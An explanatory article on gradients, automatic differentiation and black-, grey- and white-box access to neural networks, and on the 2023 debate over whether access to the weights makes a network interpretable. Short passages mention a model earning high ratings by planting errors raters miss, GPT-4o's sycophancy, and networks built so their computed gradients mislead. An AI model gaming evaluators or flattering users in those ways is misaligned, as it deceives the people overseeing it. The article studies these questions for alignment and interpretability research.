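# Do gradients make neural networks interpretable, and what does input-output behaviour reveal?

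## What are gradients, automatic differentiation and input-output behaviour?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. It turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for each object the photograph might show. A training procedure sets the weights by starting from random values and changing them little by little until the outputs fit a collection of examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network's input-output behaviour is the rule that assigns an output to every possible input.

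A gradient lists how fast one number, such as a score, changes as each of many other numbers changes slightly while the rest stay fixed. Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its gradients almost exactly and with little computation. Recording the network's outputs requires only the ability to run it. Researchers disagree about how much either helps people understand the network.

### The network as a function

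Most neural networks are arranged in layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, adds one more weight called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed function called the activation function. The resulting values, called activations, are the inputs to the next layer. Bertoin, Gerchinovitz and colleagues (2021), in *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation*, trained a small network of this kind on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network takes 784 pixel values, passes them through layers of 2,000 and 128 units, and outputs ten scores, one per digit. It has about 1.8 million weights.

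The raw scores at the end of the network are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. A language model produces one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, so softmax gives the probability the model assigns to each token coming next.

Training uses a single number, the loss, to measure how bad the outputs are. For the digit network, the loss is large when the network assigns a small probability to the correct digit. Training computes the gradient of the average loss over a small batch of examples with respect to all the weights, moves every weight a short step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats with another batch.

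The most important activation function for what follows is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Its graph is two straight lines that meet at a kink at z = 0. The rest of a ReLU layer only multiplies by constants and adds, so a network of ReLU units computes a piecewise linear function, which is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, as *On the Number of Linear Functions Composing Deep Neural Network* (2020) explains. The input space divides into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the network, however deep, reduces to a single linear formula. An input lies on a boundary when the sum entering some unit is exactly zero.

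The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of layers, according to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023). Typical networks seem to have far fewer. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, before training, the average number of regions along a straight line through input space grows only in proportion to the number of units. Its experiments suggest that training does not bring the number of regions close to the exponential maximum. Many newer networks use GELU or Swish, which are smooth alternatives to ReLU, so their functions curve gently where a ReLU network's function has flat pieces and kinks.

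### Three gradients of one small network

A network with one hidden unit is enough to show what a gradient is:

h = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), y = 3h

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, one activation, h, and three weights: 2, −1 and 3. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the sum inside the ReLU is 1, so h = 1 and y = 3.

The input gradient is the list of rates at which y changes with x₁ and x₂. Raising x₁ from 1 to 1.01 raises the sum by 0.02 and y by 0.06, six times the change in x₁. Raising x₂ by the same amount lowers y by 0.03. The input gradient is therefore (6, −3). For an image classifier, this list has one entry per pixel, and people often draw it over the picture as a heat map called a saliency map.

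An activation gradient is the derivative with respect to an intermediate value. Here y rises by 3 for each unit of h, so the derivative of y with respect to h is 3. A weight gradient is the derivative with respect to the trained constants, with the input held fixed. If the first weight goes from 2 to 2.01, the sum rises by 0.01 and y by 0.03, so the derivative of y with respect to that weight is 3, which is easy to confuse with the weight's value of 2. Training uses weight gradients of the loss, but one can also compute the weight gradient of an output.

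All of these numbers were calculated at one point. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, the sum is −1, the ReLU outputs zero, and the input gradient is (0, 0). The boundary between the two cases is the line 2x₁ = x₂. When 2x₁ is greater than x₂, y equals exactly 6x₁ − 3x₂. Otherwise, y equals 0.

A second network, with h = ReLU(4x₁ − 2x₂) and y = 1.5h, gives the same output as the first for every input. Its input gradient at (1, 1) is also (6, −3), because the input gradient depends only on how the output varies with the input. But the derivatives with respect to h and the first weight are now both 1.5. Someone could therefore in principle work out an input gradient from input-output behaviour alone, whereas activation and weight gradients depend on how the network produces that behaviour.

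When a network has several outputs, each output has its own gradient, and the Jacobian is the matrix whose rows are those gradients. The digit network's Jacobian with respect to its input has ten rows, one per logit, and 784 columns.

### Automatic differentiation

For real networks, software computes these numbers by automatic differentiation, which calculates the derivatives of a program from the derivatives of its elementary steps. Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015), in *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, stress that the method yields numerical values rather than a formula. It relies on the chain rule of calculus. If y depends on h and h depends on z, the derivative of y with respect to z is the derivative of y with respect to h times the derivative of h with respect to z.

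The version that machine learning relies on is the reverse mode. First the software runs the program forwards and keeps every intermediate value. Then it goes through the steps backwards, from the output to the inputs, and computes for each quantity how fast the output changes with it. In the small network, write w₁ = 2, w₂ = −1 and v = 3 for the weights, a and b for the two products, and z for their sum. The backward pass fills in the last column from top to bottom:

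| Quantity | Where it comes from | Value | Derivative of y with respect to it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| y | v × h | 3 | 1 |
| v | weight | 3 | 1 × h = 1 |
| h | ReLU(z) | 1 | 1 × v = 3 |
| z | a + b | 1 | 3 × 1 = 3, since ReLU has slope 1 here |
| a | w₁ × x₁ | 2 | 3 |
| b | w₂ × x₂ | −1 | 3 |
| w₁ | weight | 2 | 3 × x₁ = 3 |
| x₁ | input | 1 | 3 × w₁ = 6 |
| w₂ | weight | −1 | 3 × x₂ = 3 |
| x₂ | input | 1 | 3 × w₂ = −3 |

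A single backward pass produced the input, activation and weight gradients. Each line used only the derivative from a line above it and a value saved during the forward pass.

When a quantity feeds into several later steps, the software adds up each step's contribution to its derivative. Baydin and colleagues use the example y = ln(x₁) + x₁x₂ − sin(x₂) at x₁ = 2, x₂ = 5. Here x₁ affects the output through the logarithm, at a rate of 1/2, and through the product, at a rate of 5, so its derivative is 5.5. In a deep network, a single early activation can influence the output along an enormous number of paths. The backward pass doesn't trace each path separately, because by the time it reaches that activation it has already computed how the later steps affect the output.

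This is also why the method takes little computation. Each elementary step of the forward computation requires a few arithmetic operations in the backward pass (for a multiplication, two more multiplications and perhaps some additions). Computing the gradient therefore takes a small multiple of the computation needed to run the program once, however many weights it has. This is called the cheap gradient principle, and *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces it to an observation by the mathematician Phil Wolfe. Baydin and colleagues report that the multiple is always below 6 and typically between 2 and 3. Baur and Strassen proved a bound of 5 for programs made only of additions and multiplications. *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation* (Bolte, Boustany and colleagues, 2022) extends the principle to programs with kinks, including ReLU networks.

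Each backward pass handles one output, so a full Jacobian for the digit network takes ten passes, one for each logit. Automatic differentiation also has a forward mode, which follows the effect of one input at a time through the program and would need 784 passes for the same Jacobian. Training involves one loss and millions of weights, so the reverse mode is much faster. It is called backpropagation when applied to neural networks, and it has been the standard way to train them since the 1980s. It can need a lot of memory, because the software must store the intermediate values until the backward pass reaches them, or else recompute them.

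An alternative is finite differences, which means changing one number slightly, running the program again, and dividing the change in the output by the size of the step. Varying n numbers takes n + 1 runs, or about 1.8 million for the weights of the digit network. The results are also approximate. If the step is too large, the function's slope may change within it, and if it is too small, the two outputs are nearly equal and rounding error swamps their difference. Baydin and colleagues timed the methods on a formula from thermodynamics with 50 variables. Finite differences took about 29 times as long as evaluating the formula, the forward mode about 8 times, and the reverse mode about twice. The ratio for the reverse mode was almost the same with 8 variables as with 50.

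Finite differences have the advantage of needing only outputs. A person who can only submit images to the digit network and read its scores could estimate the input gradient of any score with 785 queries. This method fails if the system reports only the winning digit, since a tiny change to the image will almost never change the answer. It also fails for text, because a token can't be changed slightly. Researchers who want an input gradient for a language model take it with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the model substitutes for tokens in its first step, and these are inside the model.

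### Wrong answers at kinks

Automatic differentiation is accurate to the machine's working precision, according to *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024). The exception is at kinks, such as the one in ReLU. Its slope is 0 for z < 0 and 1 for z > 0, so it has no slope at z = 0. The software must still return a value there, and the common libraries use 0.

Kakade and Lee (2018), in *Provably Correct Automatic Subdifferentiation for Qualified Programs*, show how automatic differentiation can go wrong. The expression ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x for every x, so its slope at 0 is 1. But both ReLUs have a kink at x = 0, where the software assigns each a slope of 0, so the computed slope of the whole expression is 0. Multiplying the expression by −9 and adding 10x gives x again, but now the computed slope at 0 is 10. Setting the slope of ReLU at 0 to 1/2 gives the correct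 answer in both cases, but not for ReLU(ReLU(x)) − ReLU(−x), which also equals x and would need a value of about 0.618, so no single value works for all three expressions.

This happens because automatic differentiation acts on programs rather than functions, as Bolte and Pauwels (2020) explain in *A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning*. Two programs can return the same output for every input and still receive different derivatives at a kink. This qualifies the earlier claim about input gradients. The true input gradient depends only on input-output behaviour, but the gradient that software computes can, at isolated points, depend on how someone wrote the code.

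Such points seldom matter in practice, mostly because the boundaries between flat pieces have no thickness, so an input or a set of weights chosen at random has probability zero of landing on one. Bolte and Pauwels proved that the computed gradient is the true one almost everywhere, and that training from a random start, with a randomly scaled step size, avoids with probability one the false stopping points that wrong derivatives create. In *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, Lee, Park and Aiken (2023) showed that if every unit in a network has its own bias, the computed weight gradient is right wherever a true one exists. At a kink, it is still a legitimate generalised slope, meaning one that nearby slopes or a blend of them would give.

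Because computers round numbers, the input to a ReLU can come out as exactly 0, where the function has no derivative and the software has to use a chosen slope. Bertoin and colleagues trained two copies of their digit network from the same starting weights on the same batches, setting the slope at 0 to 0 in one copy and to 1 in the other. The copies stayed identical until step 65, when the input to one unit was exactly 0, and then diverged. They also drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three layers of 256 units and ran all of MNIST through each. The choice of slope never changed a gradient at 64-bit precision, but it changed at least one gradient in 40% of the draws at 32 bits and in all of them at 16 bits.

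The 40% figure is less worrying than it sounds because each draw involved tens of millions of ReLU evaluations, and a single exact zero among them could be enough to count. A gradient taken at one input will very rarely hit an exact zero at 32 bits. The choice of slope at zero had more effect on training, where values far from 0 lowered accuracy and sometimes made learning fail, so the usual convention of 0 seems sensible. Exact zeros are more of a concern at 16 bits, a common precision for large models, although many of those models use smooth activation functions and have no ReLU kinks.

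*TorchLean* (2026), a project that proves properties of neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, proves derivatives correct one operation at a time, and its result for ReLU assumes that no input equals zero, where ReLU has no derivative. In *Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions*, Park, Park and Hwang (2026) proved that someone who exploits the way computers round can build a network with almost any chosen outputs and, at the same time, almost any chosen computed gradients. Such a network could do its job perfectly while its computed gradient was zero at every input. The theorem gives no reason to expect ordinary training to produce a network like this, but it does mean that computed gradients can safely be called "exact up to rounding" only for networks that nobody has built to mislead.

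### Query, gradient and weight access

The access a network's owner grants determines what a person can compute. With query access, a person can only submit inputs and see outputs. Gradient access adds derivatives, which the owner can compute and return without sharing the weights. With weight access, a person can run the model themselves, differentiate it, change it and record any activation.

Researchers more often use the terms black box, grey box and white box. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) use "black-box" for access through queries alone and "white-box" for full access to weights, activations and gradients, with the freedom to train the model further. They also describe an arrangement in which outsiders can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. "Grey-box" access falls between the two, and its definition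 varies by author. Casper and colleagues define it as limited access to the model's inner workings, such as some activations or the probabilities of possible outputs. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a grey-box investigator has a deployed system's logs, prompts and tool records but cannot see any of the model's internals. Some researchers also dispute the term "white box" because they deny that being able to read a network's weights makes it transparent.

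Outsiders usually have only query access to the systems that attract the most attention. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) observes that the most powerful generative models run on their providers' own machines, so outsiders can only send queries and receive text, sometimes with probabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls query access typical of most current third-party evaluations. According to Casper and colleagues, an auditor with this access can run test sets, try attacks by hand, search for bad outputs without gradients, or reuse attacks that worked on another model. Gradient-based searches and any study of the activations require more than query access.

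The two kinds of evidence therefore raise separate questions. Someone with the weights can compute any derivative, but it is unclear how much derivatives help explain what the network does and why. When people can only query the network, they need to know what they can infer from the observed inputs and outputs about untried inputs or about the network itself.

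## Does being able to read every weight make a network transparent?

In the autumn of 2023, several AI safety researchers argued publicly about this question, mostly in the comments on one another's essays. They all accepted that developers can inspect every weight and compute any gradient, but they disagreed about whether this counts as understanding a network and whether developers need to understand a network to control it.

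### Belrose's white box argument

The exchange began when Nora Belrose, then head of interpretability at the AI research group EleutherAI, called neural networks "white boxes" in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She was arguing against a moratorium on AI research, partly because she thought alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, was going better than many researchers believed.

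Belrose compares networks with brains. Nobody can see which neurons are firing across a whole human brain, and nobody has a map of the connections between them. EEG and fMRI pick up only coarse traces of activity, and implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the 86 billion neurons. Parents and animal trainers therefore have to rely on rewards, punishments and examples, and they can't be sure these will push behaviour in the intended direction. Belrose argues that if they could observe and modify everything in the brain, an algorithm could calculate exactly which changes to the synapses would produce the behaviour they wanted.

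The developers of a neural network have what Belrose calls "full read-write access" to its internals. She argues that a network is a computer program, and that people can analyse and manipulate programs however they want "at essentially no cost". Her main example is backpropagation, which developers can use to improve performance on any criterion they specify. Belrose concludes that developers have much better tools for shaping a network than anyone has for shaping a child or a pet. She also claims that gradient descent is almost impossible to trick because everything the network computes enters the calculation, but that depends on what weight gradients can detect during training.

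Most of the dispute concerned the words "analyse and manipulate". Backpropagation lets researchers manipulate a network with little computation, but Belrose's argument includes no comparable method for analysing one.

### Unlabelled parameters

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on the safety of hypothetical brain-like AI, made this objection in the comments. He imagined someone walking past a dumpster that contains a suitcase full of money. They could easily take the money, but they won't, because they don't know it is there. He compared a trained model to a program with a billion unlabelled parameters and no documentation. Reading any one parameter is trivial, but finding out what the parameters do takes a lot of work. People who work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside trained networks, spend months on a project.

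Belrose replied that running a gradient-based optimiser on a network takes essentially no effort, and that she thought this was sufficient for good-enough alignment. She described her own interpretability work as "icing on the cake", and was pessimistic about the usefulness of tracing circuits inside networks. Her reply defends the claim that networks are easy to manipulate, but doesn't show that they are easy to analyse, which was the part Byrnes had questioned.

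Another commenter, Rafael Harth, offered a charitable reading of the original claim. Taking measurements of a brain requires expensive equipment, while anyone with a network's weights can get the measurements without it. In both cases someone still has to work out what the measurements mean. Harth thought the distinction was coherent but doubted that it helps much if that is the hard part, as it seems to be.

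Byrnes then offered a description he could accept, a black box with a "gradient" output channel as well as one for next-token probabilities. This fits gradient access well but understates weight access, which also allows someone to overwrite an activation, rerun the model and compare the outputs. All of this access still yields more numbers that somebody has to interpret. For one image, a backward pass through the digit network produces about 1.8 million weight derivatives, with no description of what each weight is for.

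### The binary, the knobs and the thermostat

Byrnes supported his objection by comparing a network to a one-terabyte compiled program, a file of machine instructions without the names and comments that make source code readable. An engineer given this file can look at every bit, step through the program as it runs, and use decompilation tools to turn it back into something like source code. Byrnes predicted that most engineers would still call the file closer to a black box, and would deny that they could analyse it with essentially no effort.

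The prediction about how engineers use the term is a guess, because nobody surveyed them. But the example still counts against Belrose's sentence about computer programs, since the engineer has complete read-write access to the file but would have to do a great deal of work to analyse it.

Belrose agreed about the work. She called the binary "white box in a minimal sense" and listed obstacles to moulding it into something useful. The engineer would have to decompile it and study the code, and whoever wrote it might have scrambled it on purpose. She also mentioned Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. It rules out any general procedure that takes an arbitrary program and correctly decides whether its behaviour has some property of interest. (The theorem doesn't stop an engineer from establishing facts about one particular program.)

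In Belrose's view, a network differs from a binary because it is differentiable. Changing one bit of a compiled program may do nothing, crash it or alter its behaviour in some unrelated way, and no gradient shows which bits to change to bring the output closer to a target. Backpropagation computes such gradients for a network's weights. Belrose wrote that if she had a trillion weights instead of a terabyte of code, she could fine-tune the network (train it further) to do many different things. If she worried that the original model was still present after fine-tuning and might misbehave, she could train a new network on text generated by the fine-tuned model, though this would take a lot of computation.

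Differentiability makes a network much easier to change than a binary, even for a developer who understands little about the network. The network with one hidden unit, y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), outputs 3 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. The derivative of y with respect to the last weight is 1 at that input, so a developer who wants an output of 3.3 can raise that weight from 3 to 3.3 without knowing what the inputs and the output stand for. The change also raises every other non-zero output by 10%, which the developer couldn't have learned from the value of the derivative at that one input.

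A commenter called RobertM wrote that fine-tuning might make it a little easier to study what a network represents, but that in practice researchers needed weeks or months to work out tiny slices of large language models that were already two generations old. This described the field in 2023 only roughly, but it was fair evidence against the claim that analysis took essentially no effort at the time.

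Byrnes answered the differentiability argument with two examples. The first is a black box with lots of knobs on the outside. A person can change what the box does by turning the knobs, but may have no idea what is happening inside. The second is an old-fashioned thermostat with a broken dial. Inside it, a strip of two metals bends as the temperature changes and operates a switch at one fixed temperature. Nobody can adjust the thermostat, yet Byrnes said he could explain how it works in 30 seconds. A system can therefore be easy to change but hard to understand, or the reverse.

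The two devices show that Belrose cannot infer understanding from differentiability alone. They do not show how much being able to change something helps people understand it. A network has billions of weights in exactly known locations, and a researcher can experiment by changing any of them, observing the result, restoring the original value and trying again. Neuroscientists would find a brain much easier to study if it allowed such experiments. Weight access therefore removes a practical obstacle to understanding a network, but researchers still have to design the experiments and interpret the results.

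### Control without understanding

Belrose and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, repeated the white box argument later in 2023 in their essay "AI is easy to control", where they estimated the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, long known for theoretical work on AI safety, objected that having the weights is very far from understanding what goes on inside the network. He saw access to the weights as a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined it. He also expected researchers to learn how to make AI systems much more capable before they learned enough to align them, because a person studying a network's internals would easily notice inefficiencies to fix.

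Pope replied that Soares had misunderstood the argument, which had almost nothing to do with mechanistic interpretability. The claim was that white-box optimisation controls a system better than black-box optimisation does. White-box optimisation uses the system's internals to calculate which changes to make, while black-box optimisation tries changes and keeps those that improve results, without using the internals. Pope said this advantage holds even if the person running the optimiser has no idea how the system works inside.

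This makes the claim clearer and narrower. If the method works equally well for someone with no idea how the network functions, its success isn't evidence that anyone understands the network. Soares's objection about the slow pace of interpretability research therefore doesn't address the claim Pope was defending. It still applies to anyone who takes "white box" to mean that developers can explain what their models do, and the sentence about analysing programs at essentially no cost encourages that reading.

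In the comments on Byrnes's later response to the joint essay, Sam Marks raised a problem with controlling a network without understanding it. He agreed that white-box access is one of several advantages that aligning networks has over aligning humans, but he worried about the difference between what looks good to evaluators and what they want. Backpropagation works on a criterion that developers can compute, such as a score based on human ratings. If a model earns high ratings by introducing errors that the raters miss, the gradient will reinforce those errors. A developer would then want to know how the model was producing its answers, as well as how to change them.

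### What both sides could accept

Byrnes had been using "black box" for a system that people can't explain, while Belrose's usage is close to Casper and colleagues' definition of white-box access. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), Byrnes wrote that Charles Foster, another participant in the debate, had convinced him that different fields use "black box" and "white box" differently, and he asked everyone to stop using both terms.

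He instead proposed two statements that he hoped everyone could accept. The first concerns a language model that reliably outputs "apple" after a certain prompt. He wrote that finding a satisfying intuitive explanation of why it outputs "apple" rather than "banana" might take decades of work. The behaviour of bridges, aeroplanes and ordinary software usually takes far less time to explain. If an aeroplane tends to pitch left in unusually low air pressure, its designers can probably work out why fairly quickly. Developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, can often explain a reliable behaviour of it in minutes. Some bugs take years to understand, but they are rare.

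The other statement is that anyone who trains a language model can see all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights. Nobody can do this with an animal's brain. Even a mouse has far too many neurons for researchers to measure and manipulate them all in real time. Byrnes thought neither statement was enough by itself to make someone optimistic or pessimistic about AI.

Kaj Sotala questioned the estimate of decades in a comment on Byrnes's essay. He guessed that researchers would have a fairly rigorous theory and set of tools for such questions in less than a decade, as long as the field didn't keep switching to architectures that made earlier work irrelevant. He would accept Byrnes's statement if "might" meant a chance of at least 10%. He also said he hadn't thought much about the question before, so his estimate is an intuition, as is Byrnes's.

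Belrose responded to the same statement in another discussion. She doubted that any complete description of a language model could be intuitive, because it would be too complex for a person to hold in mind. She wrote that people can interpret selected components, and that different interpretations will be useful for different purposes, as with a poem. She thought that no interpretation was guaranteed to be the best tool for keeping a model safe, and that gradient-based training had a much better record. By this point she and Byrnes largely agreed about how hard it is to explain a model's output, but they still disagreed about how much that matters for safety.

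### Kinds of opacity and transparency

Philosophers and social scientists had already drawn distinctions that help separate the part of this dispute that is about words from the rest. In a 2009 article on computer simulation, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person doesn't know all of its epistemically relevant elements. These are roughly the facts about the process that matter for knowledge. On this definition, a claim that a network is opaque is incomplete unless it specifies the person and the time.

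People can also disagree about which elements are relevant. A developer who wants to lower a loss may need only the loss and its gradient. Someone who wants an explanation of an output also needs to know the roles of the internal components, which a list of a billion weights doesn't include. Belrose and Byrnes could therefore both apply Humphreys's definition correctly to the same network and reach different verdicts. Humphreys had a separate term, essential epistemic opacity, for processes whose relevant elements a person could never know, given the kind of being a person is. Access to today's weights doesn't settle whether deep networks are opaque in this stronger sense.

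In 2016, Jenna Burrell, who studies the social effects of technology, described three sources of opacity in machine learning. Companies and institutions keep their systems secret. Most people lack the technical skill to read code. And even experts have trouble understanding learning algorithms, because calculations over very many variables don't match the way people reason. One of her examples is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe a digit as a combination of loops and strokes, but the network's hidden units don't divide the task into such parts.

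Publishing a model's weights ends the secrecy about them, though the company may still keep its training data private. Education can help more people read the code. But even with both, the network's calculation still doesn't match the way people reason, which is the kind of opacity Byrnes meant when he wrote about unlabelled parameters. Belrose's contrast with brains concerns a different barrier, the difficulty of taking measurements, which doesn't arise for a network whose weights are available.

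The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in 2020. Functional transparency means knowing the algorithm that a system as a whole follows. Structural transparency means knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency means knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, including the hardware and data it used.

### "Apple" rather than "banana"

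Creel's distinctions help clarify what someone with the weights knows about Byrnes's example. Suppose the logit for "apple" is 2 higher than the logit for "banana", so softmax makes "apple" about 7.4 times as probable as "banana".

Access to the weights provides much of what run transparency requires. With the same prompt, software and hardware, a person can repeat the computation, record every activation, and trace the arithmetic that made one logit larger than the other. This is much more than anyone can know about a human being who answers "apple". But the record contains billions of operations, and a reader could check each of them without getting any closer to a satisfying explanation of the output.

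Gradients extend this knowledge to runs that differ very slightly from the actual one. One backward pass gives the rate at which the gap between the two logits would change with each activation, weight and entry in the prompt's embeddings. A developer could use the weight gradient to train the model in a few small steps until it answered "banana". They would then control the output without having found out why it had been "apple", which is the situation Pope described.

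Structural transparency depends on what counts as the code. Engineers understand the program that runs a language model, but the same program could output a different word if someone loaded different weights, so understanding the program doesn't explain why the model chose a particular word. If the weights count as part of the code, structural transparency also requires knowing how groups of weights carry out the steps of the model's method. A person can read the value of every weight without knowing this.

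Byrnes's question is mainly about functional transparency, which means knowing the method that leads from this prompt to this word. The model might copy "apple" from earlier in the prompt, complete a sentence it memorised in training, or pick a fruit that fits a colour the prompt mentions. All three methods could produce "apple" here, but they would produce different words on other prompts. To tell them apart, an investigator could remove the earlier mention of "apple", change the colour, or overwrite some activations and rerun the model. Someone with the weights can do these experiments easily, but still has to think of the candidate methods to test.

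In 2021, the philosopher Carlos Zednik argued that different people need different kinds of questions answered before a system stops being opaque to them. He sorted these questions into three levels that the neuroscientist David Marr had developed for studying vision. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers how it does so, and the implementation level covers what physically carries out the computation.

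Querying the model is enough to show that it outputs "apple" after this prompt. Why it learned to do so depends partly on its training data, which nobody can simply read off the weights. A developer with access to the weights can see every component that might be involved, but needs some idea of how the model produces its answer to pick out the important ones. A developer who only wants the model to output "banana" doesn't need to know this, because gradient descent will find a suitable change to the weights. Someone who has to decide whether to trust the answer "apple", or predict what the model will output after a different prompt, has more reason to learn how it works.

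## Are deep networks opaque by nature?

Someone who calls deep networks opaque may mean that nobody understands them yet, that they are harder to understand than other systems with the same abilities, or that people could never understand them. Few researchers dispute that nobody yet understands large networks in detail, but this alone doesn't establish either of the stronger claims.

### Grown rather than designed

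Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has called the weights of modern networks "giant inscrutable matrices". A matrix is a table of numbers, and each layer stores its weights in one or more of them. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares describe AI systems as "grown, not crafted". Engineers write the program that adjusts the weights, but not the procedure the finished network follows. The book compares the weights to a person's DNA, which a biologist can read in full without being able to tell how that person will think or act.

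Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, contrasts networks with ordinary software in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but nobody can explain precisely why a language model summarising a financial document chooses one word over another. He also reports that Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million "features" in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. A feature is a combination of units whose activity corresponds to a concept people recognise, such as hedging or hesitating. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more, in which case the researchers had found at most about 3%. The billion is a guess, and a list of features doesn't explain how the model combines them.

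Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who defends interpretability research, concedes that it has done little for safety so far. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes how OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to particular weights or activations.

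Neural networks come without documentation because they are grown, but they may still have a readable description. Plants also grow, and botanists understand a good deal about them. Amodei agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that networks are grown, yet he would bet strongly that within 5 to 10 years researchers will be able to diagnose problems reliably even in very advanced models.

### A network that researchers took apart

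In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) showed that training can produce weights that people can explain. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 and 50 make 37. The network had a single layer and saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in training. It memorised those pairs early on and only much later began to answer the others correctly, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

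The researchers found that the network had learned to add by rotating around a circle. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of the angle 2πka/113, for a few whole numbers k. The middle of the network combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, to obtain the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b. A sum above 113 goes past the full circle and starts again, so it has the same position on the circle as its remainder after division by 113. For each possible answer c, the network computes a logit that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the values of k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

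The network needs several values of k because any single value barely separates the right answer, with a cosine of 1, from the closest wrong answer, with a cosine of 0.998. The main network in the study used 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these five count equally, the right answer gets a total of 5, and the number one above it gets about −2.

The five waves accounted for 95% of the variation in the logits. Removing them ruined the network's performance, while removing everything else from the logits slightly improved it. These interventions make the explanation much more convincing than one that only fits the outputs.

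The task was tiny, however, and the explanation used trigonometry that the researchers already knew. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues changed details of the architecture and found networks that gave the same answers by another method, so a correct explanation of one network may be wrong for another with identical behaviour.

### The matrices or the task

In the 2023 essay *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices*, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn argued that large models are hard to understand mainly because of what they learn. 1a3orn thinks that obviously no other kind of model would be simpler if it were trained on all human text until it predicted words as well as GPT-4. People write about almost everything, so a model that predicts their writing well has to represent a great deal about the world, whatever its parts are. 1a3orn adds that matrices are comparatively convenient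 to study. Brain-like units that fire at irregular times would be harder to follow, and reading the strength of a connection in a physical artificial neuron could be a major undertaking.

This argument is hard to test because nobody has built another kind of system that matches a large language model. But on at least one task where a comparison is possible, addition modulo 113, a network is harder to understand than another system of equal ability. A programmer can write the calculation in one line that any other programmer can read, while Nanda and colleagues needed a research project to find the method in their network's weights. Nobody knows how to write such a program for language, and one learned from data might be as hard to read as a network.

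John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, doubts that models built from logic or probability are more readable than networks. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* starts from a textbook diagram in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of which can make a pavement wet. Wentworth argues that the diagram seems easy to understand because of its English labels. Without them, it is a handful of unnamed boxes joined by arrows. A system that learned such a diagram from data, with millions of boxes, would have no labels unless someone worked out what each box stood for. Even if a person labels a box "rain", nothing in the diagram guarantees that the box tracks rain.

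This is a good argument against judging a model by its format, but it doesn't fully support the title. If people design the boxes and decide how to measure each one, they start out knowing things about the boxes that nobody knows about the units of a trained network. That advantage shrinks as the system learns more of its own structure. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) similarly questions the common claim that linear models, which only add up weighted inputs, are interpretable and deep networks are not. A linear model with ten thousand obscure inputs is no easier to understand than a small network.

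Anyone with the weights of a ReLU network can also rewrite it exactly as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions with a result at the end of each path. Duy Nguyen and colleagues published such a conversion in 2020, and Caglar Aytekin described one in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (2022). Each ReLU supplies one question, whether the sum entering it is positive. Once all the answers are known, the network reduces to a linear formula. The one-unit network y = 3 × ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) becomes a tree with a single question, whether 2x₁ is greater than x₂.

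Describing the handwritten-digit network as a tree does not help anyone understand it. The network has 2,128 hidden units, so a tree with one question per unit could have 2²¹²⁸ endings, a number with 641 digits. Many combinations of answers can never occur, but even without them the tree would be too large to read. A person could follow the path for a single image through its 2,128 questions, but each question would concern a weighted sum of up to 784 pixels, so the path would be no more informative than a record of the network's arithmetic.

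### Models built to be readable

If format isn't enough, developers might still choose small models whose parts have clear meanings. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case for this in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019). She argues that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong for some inputs, because an explanation that always matched the model would make the model unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, a judge or doctor can't tell which cases fall in the other 10%.

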